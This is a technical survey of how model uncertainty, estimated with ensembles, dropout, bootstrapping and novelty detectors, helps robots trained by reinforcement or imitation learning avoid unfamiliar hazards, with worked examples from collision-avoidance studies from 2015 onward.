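# Model uncertainty as a way to avoid novel hazards in reinforcement learning and imitation learning

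## Unfamiliar hazards, learned policies and model uncertainty

Robots that learn from data tend to work well in situations that resemble the data and unpredictably elsewhere. Model uncertainty is a learned model's estimate of how poorly its training data covers the current situation. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to make robots safer by having them keep away, slow down or call for a person where this estimate is high. They have done more of this in reinforcement learning, where robots learn by trial and error, than in imitation learning, where robots copy an expert.

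*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives a typical case. An autonomous shuttle or rover learns in simulation to drive among pedestrians who make room for it, as it does for them. On a real campus it meets someone on a small personal vehicle who does not give way. Its network still outputs its best guess at an action, which may well work only if the rider moves aside, and the output does not indicate that the situation is new.

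The rider is a *novel hazard*, meaning a dangerous obstacle, state or event of a kind absent from the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) is a wider term for any input unlike the training data, dangerous or not. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may well be OOD but is no more dangerous than any other pedestrian. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from having to determine whether something is harmful when a model can at best detect that it is unfamiliar.

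### What each learner has seen

A *policy* is the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the robot tries actions and receives rewards or costs, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that turned out well. In *imitation learning*, the robot learns from demonstrations, usually given by a person steering it. The simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. Either kind of learner can also use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of an action, often in a compressed (latent) representation of the observations. A planner then compares the predicted results of several actions before the robot takes one. The collision predictors of 2017 and 2018 are narrow world models, since they predict only whether a sequence of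 actions will end in a crash.

RL data can contain crashes, and more or less has to. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* that a robot can learn the outcome of an action only by taking it, so it must have some collisions, preferably slow ones, to learn to avoid them. Their robots stored each stretch of driving or flying with a label of one if a collision followed and zero if none did. Demonstrations usually have no such labels, and no collisions to label, because a competent expert doesn't hit things. A cloned policy therefore learns what the expert did near an obstacle but not how bad the alternatives would have been. Some human data does include crashes. Kahn and colleagues started their experiments with a real quadrotor from six flights by a human pilot, two of which were crashes, though they used the flights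 to train a collision predictor and not to clone the pilot.

None of this gives either learner information about the novel hazard itself, but the RL robot has a learned notion of "collision" that might carry over to a new object.

Cloned policies can also create unfamiliar situations through their own mistakes, a problem known as the *compounding error* of behavioural cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps. One mistake can put the robot somewhere the expert never was. The training error guarantees nothing there, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. There are T opportunities for a first mistake, each with probability ε and each leading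 to up to T wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

Two video games in the same paper show this. In a kart-racing game, the cloned controller kept falling off the track even as the researchers added more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck right against one, where it had no example to follow. The obstacles were of a familiar kind, but the policy's own actions had put it at an unfamiliar distance from them. As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, adds the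 answers to the data and trains again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The bound does not settle how much compounding error matters in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners often find cloning effective, and that naive cloning could solve the benchmarks then in common use, so those benchmarks revealed little about the problem. For robots, however, later theoretical results are more pessimistic. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, the error of a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or generate actions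 with a diffusion model did much better, and both methods are popular in current robot learning. A separate theorem shows that plain cloning can suffice if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough.

### Lack of data and plain chance

An uncertainty estimate that rises where training data is missing would help with both the rider and Mario's obstacle. To be useful, it has to exclude uncertainty that more data would not remove. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may turn left or right, and Lütjens and colleagues note that even endless real-world training would leave some such cases ambiguous, because the robot cannot observe what the pedestrian intends. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance or hidden information, is called *aleatoric*. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, and would shrink with more of it, is *epistemic*; many papers call it model uncertainty.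 *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the usual introduction to the distinction.

A robot needs to treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. The model's predicted chance of a collision already includes aleatoric uncertainty, and a planner can weigh that chance against the benefit of reaching the destination. When the uncertainty is epistemic, the predicted chance itself may be wrong.

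The phrase "would shrink with more data" does not specify which data, and this matters for novel hazards. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example with two types of input. All the training data is of the first type, where the labels are fair coin flips. For the second type, a hidden bit determines the label. No amount of first-type data reveals anything about that bit, but a single second-type observation reveals it completely. The uncertainty about the bit is epistemic, yet more of the same data never reduces it. Similarly, a million more encounters with cooperative pedestrians could leave a robot just as uncertain about the uncooperative rider. The definition works as long as "more data" includes data from the relevant situations, which nobody has collected for a novel hazard.

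Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school that measures it by how much the plausible models disagree, and another by how many plausible models remain. If two models remain and they contradict each other, the first measure is at its maximum and the second is close to zero. The work on collision avoidance uses disagreement, which seems right for that purpose, since two contradictory forecasts about the road ahead are a reason for care no matter how many others the data has ruled out.

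### Reading disagreement from neural networks

A single network's output is an inadequate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, point out that a classifier can assign a probability close to one to an input far from anything in its training data. Training the network to output a variance alongside its prediction doesn't solve this. Kahn and colleagues explain that the network learns the variance from the training points, so the variance reflects how noisy those points are and need not increase on unfamiliar inputs. The common methods therefore obtain several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

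An *ensemble* does so with several separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Take one network design and make several copies, five by default, each with its own random starting weights.
2. Train every copy separately on the same data, shuffled differently for each.
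3. At run time, feed the new input to all of them. The average is the prediction, and the spread serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Dense training data pushes all the copies of the model towards the same answer, but where there is no data, their answers can differ because they depend partly on each copy's random initialization.

*Bootstrapping* makes the networks differ further by training each one on its own resample of the data. The procedure draws N examples at random from the original N, putting each one back before the next draw, so some examples turn up more than once and others not at all. A rare event will be in some networks' data and missing from others', so their predictions for similar events will tend to differ. However, each network trains on less data, since a resample contains on average only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues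 found that resampling made their results worse and that random starts and shuffling were enough, but the collision predictors were still trained with bootstrapping.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of units on each pass through the network, which stops units from depending too closely on one another. Engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different units off, and take the mean as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. This takes little compute, but *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) argues that dropout only varies the predictions locally around one fitted network, whereas separately trained networks can fit the data quite differently. Kahn and colleagues likewise warn that dropout underestimates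 uncertainty. Lütjens and colleagues combined dropout with bootstrapping by running five bootstrapped networks twenty times each with dropout on, which gave a hundred predictions per decision in about 32 milliseconds.

A small made-up example shows what the spread adds. Five networks estimate the probability of a collision for three possible actions:

| Action | Five predictions | Mean | Variance of the predictions (epistemic) | Average of p(1 − p) (aleatoric) |
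|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.45, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

A planner that uses only the mean treats A and B the same. But the predictions for A agree closely, while for B four networks predict almost no risk and the fifth predicts a risk of nearly one half. The variance for B is about 150 times that for A. The last two columns use the split from *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), in which total uncertainty for a yes-or-no outcome is the average of p(1 − p) over the predictions (aleatoric) plus the variance of p (epistemic). The total is 0.09 for both A and B, but practically all of it is aleatoric for A, while about a third is epistemic for B.

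Action C is the most dangerous of the three but has no epistemic uncertainty. All five networks estimate its risk at 0.5, as they might if pedestrians in the training data had stepped into the road half the time. More data of that kind would leave the estimate at 0.5. The planner should reject C as well, but it can do so using the mean alone.

A figure like 0.031 is hard to interpret on its own. Young shows that when networks fit their training data exactly, which the paper considers the case closest to an ordinary ensemble, the variance is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting fixes its scale. The theorem covers an idealised case and doesn't show that disagreement is useless, but it does suggest that disagreement is safer for comparing actions within one ensemble than as an absolute measure of ignorance. It also suggests that anyone who wants an alarm threshold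 has to set it by testing.

### Acting on the estimate

The most direct use of model uncertainty is to *steer away* from unfamiliar hazards. The planner adds a penalty for variance to the cost of each action, and so takes A over B. Lütjens and colleagues first tried this in a one-dimensional test. They trained networks with obstacles only to the robot's right, then tested them with obstacles to its left. The networks got many of the new cases wrong and predicted no collision for some headings that led straight into the obstacle. But their variance was higher on the left than on the right, so a planner could use it to choose a heading that was both free and familiar. If the whole scene is new and every action has a similarly high variance, the penalty doesn't help the planner choose.

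The robot can also ask for help. In 2015, Gal and Ghahramani gave the example of a post office that passes a hard-to-read envelope to a human sorter. This approach suits imitation learning, where an expert was available at least during training. The robot needs the uncertainty estimate only to decide when to call for help, not to locate the danger, but someone must be available and able to respond in time.

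The remaining option is to stop, or to switch to a simple hand-built safety controller, once uncertainty passes a threshold. Lütjens and colleagues object that such switches are often abrupt and make the vehicle hard to predict, and that stopping or slowing isn't always safe, for instance on a highway or near someone who means harm.

Steering away, asking and stopping all rest on the assumption that what is unfamiliar may be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues argue for this using the example of a drone learning to fly in a building full of obstacles. They say catastrophic failures are likely in novel scenarios because training did not prepare the policy for them. The argument is quite convincing for a fast drone indoors, but it is weaker as a general rule because unfamiliar situations can be safe and familiar ones dangerous.

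A *false alarm* is high estimated uncertainty in a situation that is safe. For example, a robot might detour around a repainted wall or interrupt its supervisor because of a costume. One false alarm is a minor problem, but a robot that raises them all day gets little done, and people learn to ignore its calls. Kahn and colleagues suggest that overly pessimistic estimates may be one reason their real quadrotor, with the uncertainty penalty on, did not perform as well as they wanted.

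A *silent failure* is low estimated uncertainty in a dangerous situation. Lowering the threshold catches some silent failures but causes more false alarms, and it works only where the hazard raises the estimate at least a little. If all five networks give a collision probability of 0.01 for a path that ends in a crash, their variance is zero and no threshold will help.

The uncooperative pedestrian was a case of this sort. When Lütjens and colleagues trained their system among cooperative simulated agents and tested it with uncooperative ones, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may have been overconfident, or that the new agents may have resembled those in training, since cooperative agents also walk in a straight line while they are still far away. If the second explanation is right, a better estimator might not have helped much, because the network received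 positions and velocities, and these may not have been unusual until the moment when a cooperative pedestrian would have stepped aside.

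## 2017–2018: Collision predictors that penalise their own uncertainty

Before researchers built planners that penalised uncertainty, they often handled unfamiliar places by giving the robot two controllers. A learned controller drove quickly where its training data applied, a hand-built one drove slowly everywhere else, and a familiarity test chose between them. The collision predictors of 2017 and 2018 were partly meant to remove the need for the hand-built controller.

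### Driving fast with a safe fallback

*Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) presents an early version of the idea, using a radio-controlled car with a laser scanner and no map of the building. Such a car is conventionally kept safe by limiting its speed so that it can always stop within the space the scanner has already shown to be free. Under this rule, which treats everything out of sight as a possible obstacle, the car had to brake from 4 m/s to 1 m/s at a blind corner, although hallways usually continue around corners.

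To go faster, they trained a model to estimate the probability that a manoeuvre would lead to an unavoidable collision. They placed a simulated car at random positions in a building, picked a manoeuvre, and used the full map to check whether the car could still avoid a crash afterwards. The model described each situation with four numbers, among them the car's speed and its distance to the nearest known obstacle. For a new situation, it looked up past examples with similar numbers and combined them with a few imaginary ones:

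estimated risk = (imaginary collisions + similar real collisions) / (imaginary examples + similar real examples)

The imaginary examples, of which there are always five, encode the stopping rule. If the car could stop within the visible free space, none of the five is a collision; otherwise some are. In a familiar hallway, a hundred or more real examples are relevant to each decision and outweigh the five imaginary ones. In a forest, practically no real examples are relevant, so the decision follows the stopping rule.

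Suppose the car is going too fast to stop and all five imaginary examples count as collisions. With 100 similar real examples, two of which ended in a collision, the estimated risk is 7/105, or about 0.07, and the car can keep its speed. With no similar real examples, the estimated risk is 5/5, or 1, and the car has to slow down.

In simulated hallways the car drove about 80% faster than under the stopping rule alone. Richter and colleagues then made 25 maps that mixed hallways with forest and gave the model training data from hallways only. With the imaginary examples, the car reached its goal on every map. When they reduced the weight of those examples to almost nothing, it succeeded on 12% of the maps. In the forest the model then gave every action a risk of 0.5, which was reasonable given that it had no data there. But because the risk was the same for every action, the planner had no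 reason to prefer driving slowly, and the car accelerated to full speed.

The real car showed a similar pattern. After training on simulated hallways, it crossed a university building that also had large open areas. About a hundred examples supported each decision in the hallways but almost none did in the open areas, where the car relied on the stopping rule to get through.

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) used neural networks instead, because four hand-made numbers can't describe a complicated scene well. A neural network doesn't provide a count of similar past examples, so the robot tested for familiarity with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so a large error suggests a new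 kind of scene. When the error was large, the robot ignored its learned predictions and reverted to a safe hand-built behaviour. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than the safe behaviour alone would have allowed.

The fallback also let the robot learn while driving. Richter explains in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, that the robot could start with no training, drive cautiously, label its own data and gradually extend the range of places where it drove fast.

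Richter and Roy considered ensembles and dropout for the familiarity test, but doubted that these methods would give accurate estimates on inputs very different from the training data. But their own design needs a fallback that is safe everywhere, and the stopping rule is close to safe among walls and furniture but not among moving people. The detector also classifies the image only as a whole, so it can't indicate which direction to avoid.

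### Slowing down when the networks disagree

Kahn and colleagues wanted to keep a robot's collisions at low speed during training without relying on a hand-built controller that could recover from any unsafe situation. So they made the planner's estimate of risk go up whenever the model was uncertain.

Their predictor takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls, and outputs the probability of a collision within the next second or two. It was tiny by current standards. The quadrotor's images were 16 by 16 grey pixels, and each network had two layers of 40 units. The network computes a score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function (or *sigmoid*), L(*f*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of −3 becomes a probability of 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.95.

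Running several bootstrapped networks with dropout switched on gives several scores for the same image and controls. The *risk-averse estimate* of the collision probability is

P = L(E[*f*] + λ · SD[*f*])

where E[*f*] is the mean of the scores, SD[*f*] is their standard deviation, and λ is a number, zero or more, that the engineer chooses to set the degree of caution. Take a mean score of −3 and a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 0 the estimate is L(−3), or 0.05. With λ = 2 it is L(−3 + 4) = L(1), or 0.73. The planner then treats a manoeuvre that looks 95% safe on average as one that will probably end in a crash.

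The formula uses the spread of the scores, not the spread of the probabilities. This matters because the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so large differences between very negative scores become tiny differences between probabilities. Suppose two networks give scores of −4 and −16, which have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 6. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018 and practically zero, with a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.009 each. If the planner added two standard deviations to the mean probability, it would get 0.027 and carry on. Adding two standard deviations of the scores to the mean score gives L(−10 + 12) = L(2), or 0.88.

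The estimate of 0.88 is debatable. Both networks' predictions are below 2%, and the estimate is high only because they differ in how far below. Scores have no upper or lower limit, and training can push them far from zero on easy examples, so their spread can be large even when the difference has no practical meaning. Working with scores therefore avoids some silent failures but causes some false alarms. This is probably the right trade-off for a robot that has just started to learn and can break.

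The planner adds the risk to the cost of each possible action:

cost = task cost + P · λ_coll · speed²

The task cost measures how far the robot's velocity is from the desired velocity, and λ_coll sets the weight of collisions relative to the task. The collision cost squares the robot's speed, so a crash at 2 m/s counts four times as much as one at 1 m/s, and a crash at walking pace adds little.

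For example, suppose a quadrotor should fly at 1.6 m/s, the task cost is the shortfall in speed, λ_coll is 1, and, for simplicity, the risk estimate is the same at all speeds. With an estimate of 0.05, the total cost at full speed is 0.05 × 1.6², or 0.13, and slowing down would add more to the task cost than it would take off the collision cost. With an estimate of 0.73, the total cost at full speed is 1.87. At 0.7 m/s it is only 1.26, of which 0.9 is for the shortfall and 0.36 for the risk, so the robot slows to about 0.7 m/s without needing a separately programmed cautious mode.

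At every time step, the planner uses a new image to compute this cost for each action sequence in a fixed set, then carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost. This scheme is called *model-predictive control*. For the quadrotor, the set consisted of 190 straight paths at various angles and speeds. Since the paths differ in angle, the robot can also turn towards a direction where its networks' predictions agree. But if they disagree in every direction, the robot can only reduce the cost by slowing down.

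Training alternates between driving and learning:

1. The robot makes several runs with the current predictor and planner.
2. It adds the images, controls and collision labels to the data from all earlier rounds.
3. The algorithm draws a resample of the data for each network and trains the networks on it.
4. The robot makes its next runs with the retrained predictor.

In the early rounds the networks' predictions differ in most situations, so the robot moves slowly and its collisions are gentle. Training on these collisions brings the predictions into agreement, and the robot speeds up.

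### What happened to the quadrotors and the car

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a single post with a 20 cm radius at 0.5 m/s. They used 50 networks and ran each experiment five times, with 20 rounds of 20 flights. With λ = 0, the quadrotor ended up close to the desired speed but had high-speed collisions while learning. With λ above zero, its collisions were fewer and slower, but it also learned more slowly. For large values of λ, it never reached the best performance.

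Any penalty might make a robot more timid, whether or not it depends on uncertainty, so Kahn and colleagues tested replacing the term λ · SD[*f*] with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training any safer and made the quadrotor worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but performance dropped substantially. This is to be expected, because adding 100 to any ordinary score gives a collision probability of practically 1, so the planner gets almost the same prediction for the post as for open space.

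They also tried giving collisions a higher weight λ_coll without using uncertainty, and this didn't reduce the number of collisions either. A likely reason is that when a network is wrongly confident that a path is free, its risk estimate is close to zero, so increasing the weight changes little.

These controls are the paper's best evidence that disagreement between the networks contained information about the quadrotor's surroundings. The experiments with real robots had no such controls and compared only λ = 0 with one positive value.

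The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. It used five networks instead of 50 so the computer could keep up with the flight. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision, so the count depends partly on the pilot's judgement. Over five repetitions, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at higher speeds, but it did not fly as well at the end. Kahn and colleagues mention overly pessimistic estimates, and also that the planner does not actively look for better strategies and can get stuck with a mediocre one. A robot that avoids situations it is uncertain about does not collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

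The car was a one-tenth scale model that had to drive at 1.2 m/s in any direction without hitting an obstacle or the side walls. It was sturdy enough to survive crashes at full speed, so nobody had to intervene, and training started without human demonstrations. Each experiment took about 15 minutes of driving. With λ = 1 the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0. By the end both versions completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision, at similar speeds. The 13% difference comes from two experiments per setting, so it could easily be due to chance. The results from simulation and from the real quadrotor are better evidence.

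None of these experiments included a novel hazard in the strict sense. The obstacles stayed the same throughout and were new only in that the robot began with little or no data about them. The experiments therefore did not test whether networks that had come to agree about posts and walls would disagree again when something else appeared, which is a harder requirement than disagreeing before they have much data.

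### Steering away from pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues addressed this harder requirement. They fully trained a robot, changed something, and then checked whether the uncertainty rose and whether the robot collided less often as a result. They also replaced the fixed obstacle with a moving one.

A single image is not enough input when the obstacle is moving, because a pedestrian's future path depends on their past movement. The predictor is therefore an ensemble of LSTM (*long short-term memory*) networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. Each network receives the pedestrian's recent positions and velocities, the pedestrian's size, the position of the robot's goal and the robot's past actions. For each of 11 possible headings, it predicts the probability that the robot will collide.

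Unlike a wall, the pedestrian reacts to the robot, which is a reason to use reinforcement learning here. Lütjens and colleagues point out that a network trained on a fixed dataset, like Richter and Roy's, would not learn how others respond to the policy that uses its predictions.

The planner picks the heading with the lowest value of

cost = λ_v · Var + λ_c · E + λ_g · time

Here E is the mean of the predicted collision probabilities, Var is their variance, and time is the estimated time to the goal in a straight line from the end of the manoeuvre. The final weights were λ_v = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2. Suppose the robot can go straight on or make a detour, with these made-up predictions:

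| | Mean | Variance | Time | Cost without the variance term | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5 | 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 | 12.5 + 8 = 20.5 |
| Detour | 0.05 | 0.005 | 6 | 1.25 + 12 = 13.25 | 13.25 + 1 = 14.25 |

The robot makes the detour only with the variance term, because the detour's lower collision risk alone doesn't make up for the extra time. At these weights, an extra 0.01 of variance is penalised as much as one more unit of time or an extra 0.08 of collision probability.

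Unlike the cost that Kahn and colleagues used, this penalty doesn't shrink when the robot slows down, so the robot can lower it only by choosing another heading. Each method suits its setting, because multiplying by speed squared assumes that a stationary robot is safe, which is true next to a post but not in front of a moving vehicle. However, slowing down gives a robot more time when no heading looks better than the others. The two methods could be combined, with one penalty on speed and another on direction.

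Adding mean and variance in this way can make the planner prefer a certain crash to a possible one. Suppose one of five networks predicts a collision with probability 1 and the other four with probability 0. The mean is 0.2 and the variance 0.16, so the two terms add up to 5 + 32 = 37. If all five networks predict a collision with probability 1, the mean is 1 and the variance 0, so the terms add up to only 25. If these were the only two options and took equally long, the planner would choose the certain crash. This can't happen with the risk-averse estimate from 2017, which is a probability and so never exceeds 1. The planner may seldom face such a choice, because it has 11 headings to choose from, but the weights still need to be chosen carefully.

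Lütjens and colleagues also take the variance of the probabilities, after the sigmoid, although Kahn and colleagues had warned against this. If all the networks predict a risk close to zero, the variance will be close to zero too, however much their scores before the sigmoid differ.

### Seeking uncertainty first, avoiding it later

A robot that avoids uncertainty from the start of its training explores too little, as may have happened with the real quadrotor. Lütjens and colleagues solved this by raising the variance weight steadily from −50,000 to 200. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward. At the beginning, a heading with 0.01 more variance than another scores 500 points better, which outweighs everything else in the objective, so the robot goes wherever its networks disagree most.

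They tested this with a fixed obstacle between the robot and its goal. When the obstacle was close to the starting point, a robot with a constant variance weight kept heading for the goal and never found a way around it, and about 80% of its runs ended in a collision. With the rising weight, the robot had fewer collisions on average over five training sessions. When the obstacle was further away and easier to avoid, both versions learned to avoid almost all collisions.

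This works only where crashes do no harm. The simulated robot could seek out risky situations during training, whereas the real quadrotor and car had to be careful from the first run. Kahn and colleagues had suggested adding exploration that was more optimistic but still cautious.

### Tests with corrupted observations

For the main test, Lütjens and colleagues trained the robot with one simulated pedestrian who followed a standard avoidance rule in which both parties make room. They then changed the robot's observations in ways that had not occurred in training, by adding random noise to the pedestrian's position and velocity, dropping 20% of the observations, or hiding either the position or the velocity completely. To measure uncertainty, they added up the variances for all 11 headings and averaged the sum over many runs. They compared the robot's collisions with those of a baseline trained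 with the variance weight set to zero.

| Condition | Summed variance | Average per heading | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 | About the same |
| Added noise | 0.820 | 0.075 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 | Fewer |
| Observations dropped | 1.93 | 0.175 | About the same |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 | Fewer |

The ensemble clearly detected the changes, as its uncertainty rose in all four new conditions to between two and seven times its level in training. The variance of a set of probabilities can't be more than about 0.25, so when the position was hidden, the hundred predictions for each heading must have been split almost evenly between "collision" and "no collision".

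The size of the uncertainty was a poor guide to the danger, though. Dropped observations produced more than twice as much uncertainty as noise, but the baseline collided no more often than the uncertainty-aware robot when observations were dropped, and only took longer to reach the goal. The penalty did prevent collisions under noise, which raised the uncertainty least. An alarm based on these uncertainty levels would therefore go off for dropped observations before it went off for noise.

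It is also fairly clear how the penalty helped with noise. In an example from Lütjens and colleagues, the variance was higher for headings towards the pedestrian than for headings into free space. The uncertainty-aware robot turned away, while the baseline hit the pedestrian after five time steps. It is less clear what happened when the position was hidden. All headings must have had nearly the maximum variance, so the differences between them must have been small, although even small differences matter at a weight of 200.

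The baseline differed from the uncertainty-aware robot during training as well as in the tests, so it also missed the early phase of exploration. Both did about equally well under the training conditions, which suggests that exploration mattered little there, but it might still have made the uncertainty-aware robot more robust to change. The comparison also had no counterpart to the constant penalty of 2017. A robot with no variance term but a higher weight on expected collisions would have shown how much of the benefit came from caution in general.

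All of this took place in simulation, with one obstacle at a time. In the main test, the novelty was in the robot's sensors, not in the world. Detecting sensor faults is useful but relatively easy, because noise or a missing position makes the input itself look abnormal, whereas an uncooperative rider's position and velocity look normal at first.

### The uncooperative pedestrian

After their tests with corrupted observations, Lütjens and colleagues suggest that model uncertainty can also identify the rider who doesn't give way. But when they tested this directly, the uncertainty did not rise significantly with uncooperative agents.

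They blame an overconfident estimator, but also note that the model may generalise to a situation that people consider novel. Low uncertainty could then be correct, provided the robot also avoided these agents. They give no collision figures for this test, so it isn't clear whether the robot avoided the agents or collided with them despite its low uncertainty.

Measuring disagreement in probabilities instead of scores may also have contributed. If all the networks had learned that the pedestrian would make room, they would all have predicted a collision probability near zero, and the sigmoid would have hidden any disagreement among their scores. One could check this by measuring the variance of the scores on the same encounters.

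By the time a pedestrian's behaviour becomes unusual, the robot may be too close to use a warning. An estimator could correctly give low uncertainty at ten metres, when the pedestrian looks like any other, and high uncertainty at one metre, and still not prevent the collision. To help, it would have to estimate uncertainty about what the pedestrian might do next.

### Is the image unfamiliar, or the risk?

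*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, end of 2018) compared both designs. The researchers trained models on camera images from a small car in one building and tested them on recordings from another, with different floors, walls and hallway widths. Each model had to decide when the car should call for a person. The researchers assumed that a call always prevents the crash, and measured the share of crashes each model would have averted for a given share of time the car drove alone.

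One model was a novelty detector in the style of Richter and Roy, which triggered a call for help whenever the image looked unlike the training images. Another was a single collision predictor without an uncertainty estimate. A third was a bootstrapped ensemble, which triggered a call for help when the predicted time to collision, minus a multiple of its standard deviation, fell below two seconds.

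| Model | Crashes averted, driving alone 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Single collision predictor | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |

The novelty detector averted fewer than a quarter of crashes, whereas a car that called for help at random half of the time would be expected to avert roughly half. Adding the detector to the single collision predictor made that predictor worse. This isn't quite a fair test of the 2017 system, which used its detector to decide whether to trust a learned model at all and had a slow but safe controller to fall back on. But it does show that how unfamiliar an image is can have little to do with how dangerous the situation is.

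The single predictor, which had no measure of uncertainty, averted most of the crashes that the ensemble did. The ensemble's advantage was small when the car could call for help often, but about 15 percentage points when it had to drive alone 90% of the time.

McAllister and colleagues also proposed a way to make the ensemble respond only to unfamiliar things that matter for collisions. They trained a *variational autoencoder*, which can turn one image into several reconstructions that all resemble the training images, and the ensemble predicts the collision risk for each. If only the colour of the walls is new, the reconstructions may differ in colour, but the collision predictions will mostly agree. If an unknown object is in the way, the reconstructions may turn it into different things, and the predictions will vary more.

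In the new building, this raised the ensemble's result from 89.6% to 91.4% when the car drove alone half the time, but lowered it slightly, from 65.2% to 64.0%, when the car drove alone 90% of the time. In a separate simulation, the car met traffic cones, a hazard absent from its training environment. In the example that McAllister and colleagues show, the uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. With the reconstructions, the models also averted more crashes for the same amount of independent driving, at least when the car drove alone most of the time. The car again responded by calling for a person rather than steering around the cone. The method also depends on an encoder trained only on familiar images, and they warn that the encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar ones.

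## 2019 onwards: Tests of uncertainty estimates in unseen environments

In the 2018 traffic-cone simulation, the car only had to call for a person. A robot with nobody to call has to avoid the danger itself, perhaps at the first attempt, in a place it has never been. From 2019 onwards, several groups tested whether ensembles and learned danger detectors make this possible. Others tested whether uncertainty estimates rise on unfamiliar inputs at all, which is an assumption behind the avoidance methods.

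### Lava in new places

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a limited number of simulated environments and then gave them one attempt at each of many new ones. The new environments had the same goals, dangers and physics but different layouts, so none of them contained a novel hazard in the strict sense. The experiment tested whether agents that had met plenty of lava in training would also avoid it in places where they hadn't met any.

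The simpler of the two environments is a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping onto the lava, and either event ends the run. A run also ends after fifty steps, with no reward. Kenton and colleagues count a timeout as an acceptable failure and a step onto the lava as a catastrophe. The agent sees the whole map in the easier version, while in the harder one it sees only the three-by-three area around it and uncovers the rest as it moves.

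The basic agent was a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates the future reward for each possible action (the action's *Q-value*) and takes the action with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, it still walked into lava in some of the new ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- An ensemble of nine DQNs. The agent averages their Q-values and takes the action with the highest average.
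- A *blocking classifier*, a separate network trained on the states and actions from training, each with a label for whether a catastrophe followed. If it predicts a catastrophe for the DQN's favourite action with enough confidence, the agent tries its second choice, then its third. If no action passes, the run ends.

Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training layouts. The blocking classifier is an early example of a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. It also had a typical weakness of safety filters: with more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the plain DQN, possibly because false alarms ended some runs early.

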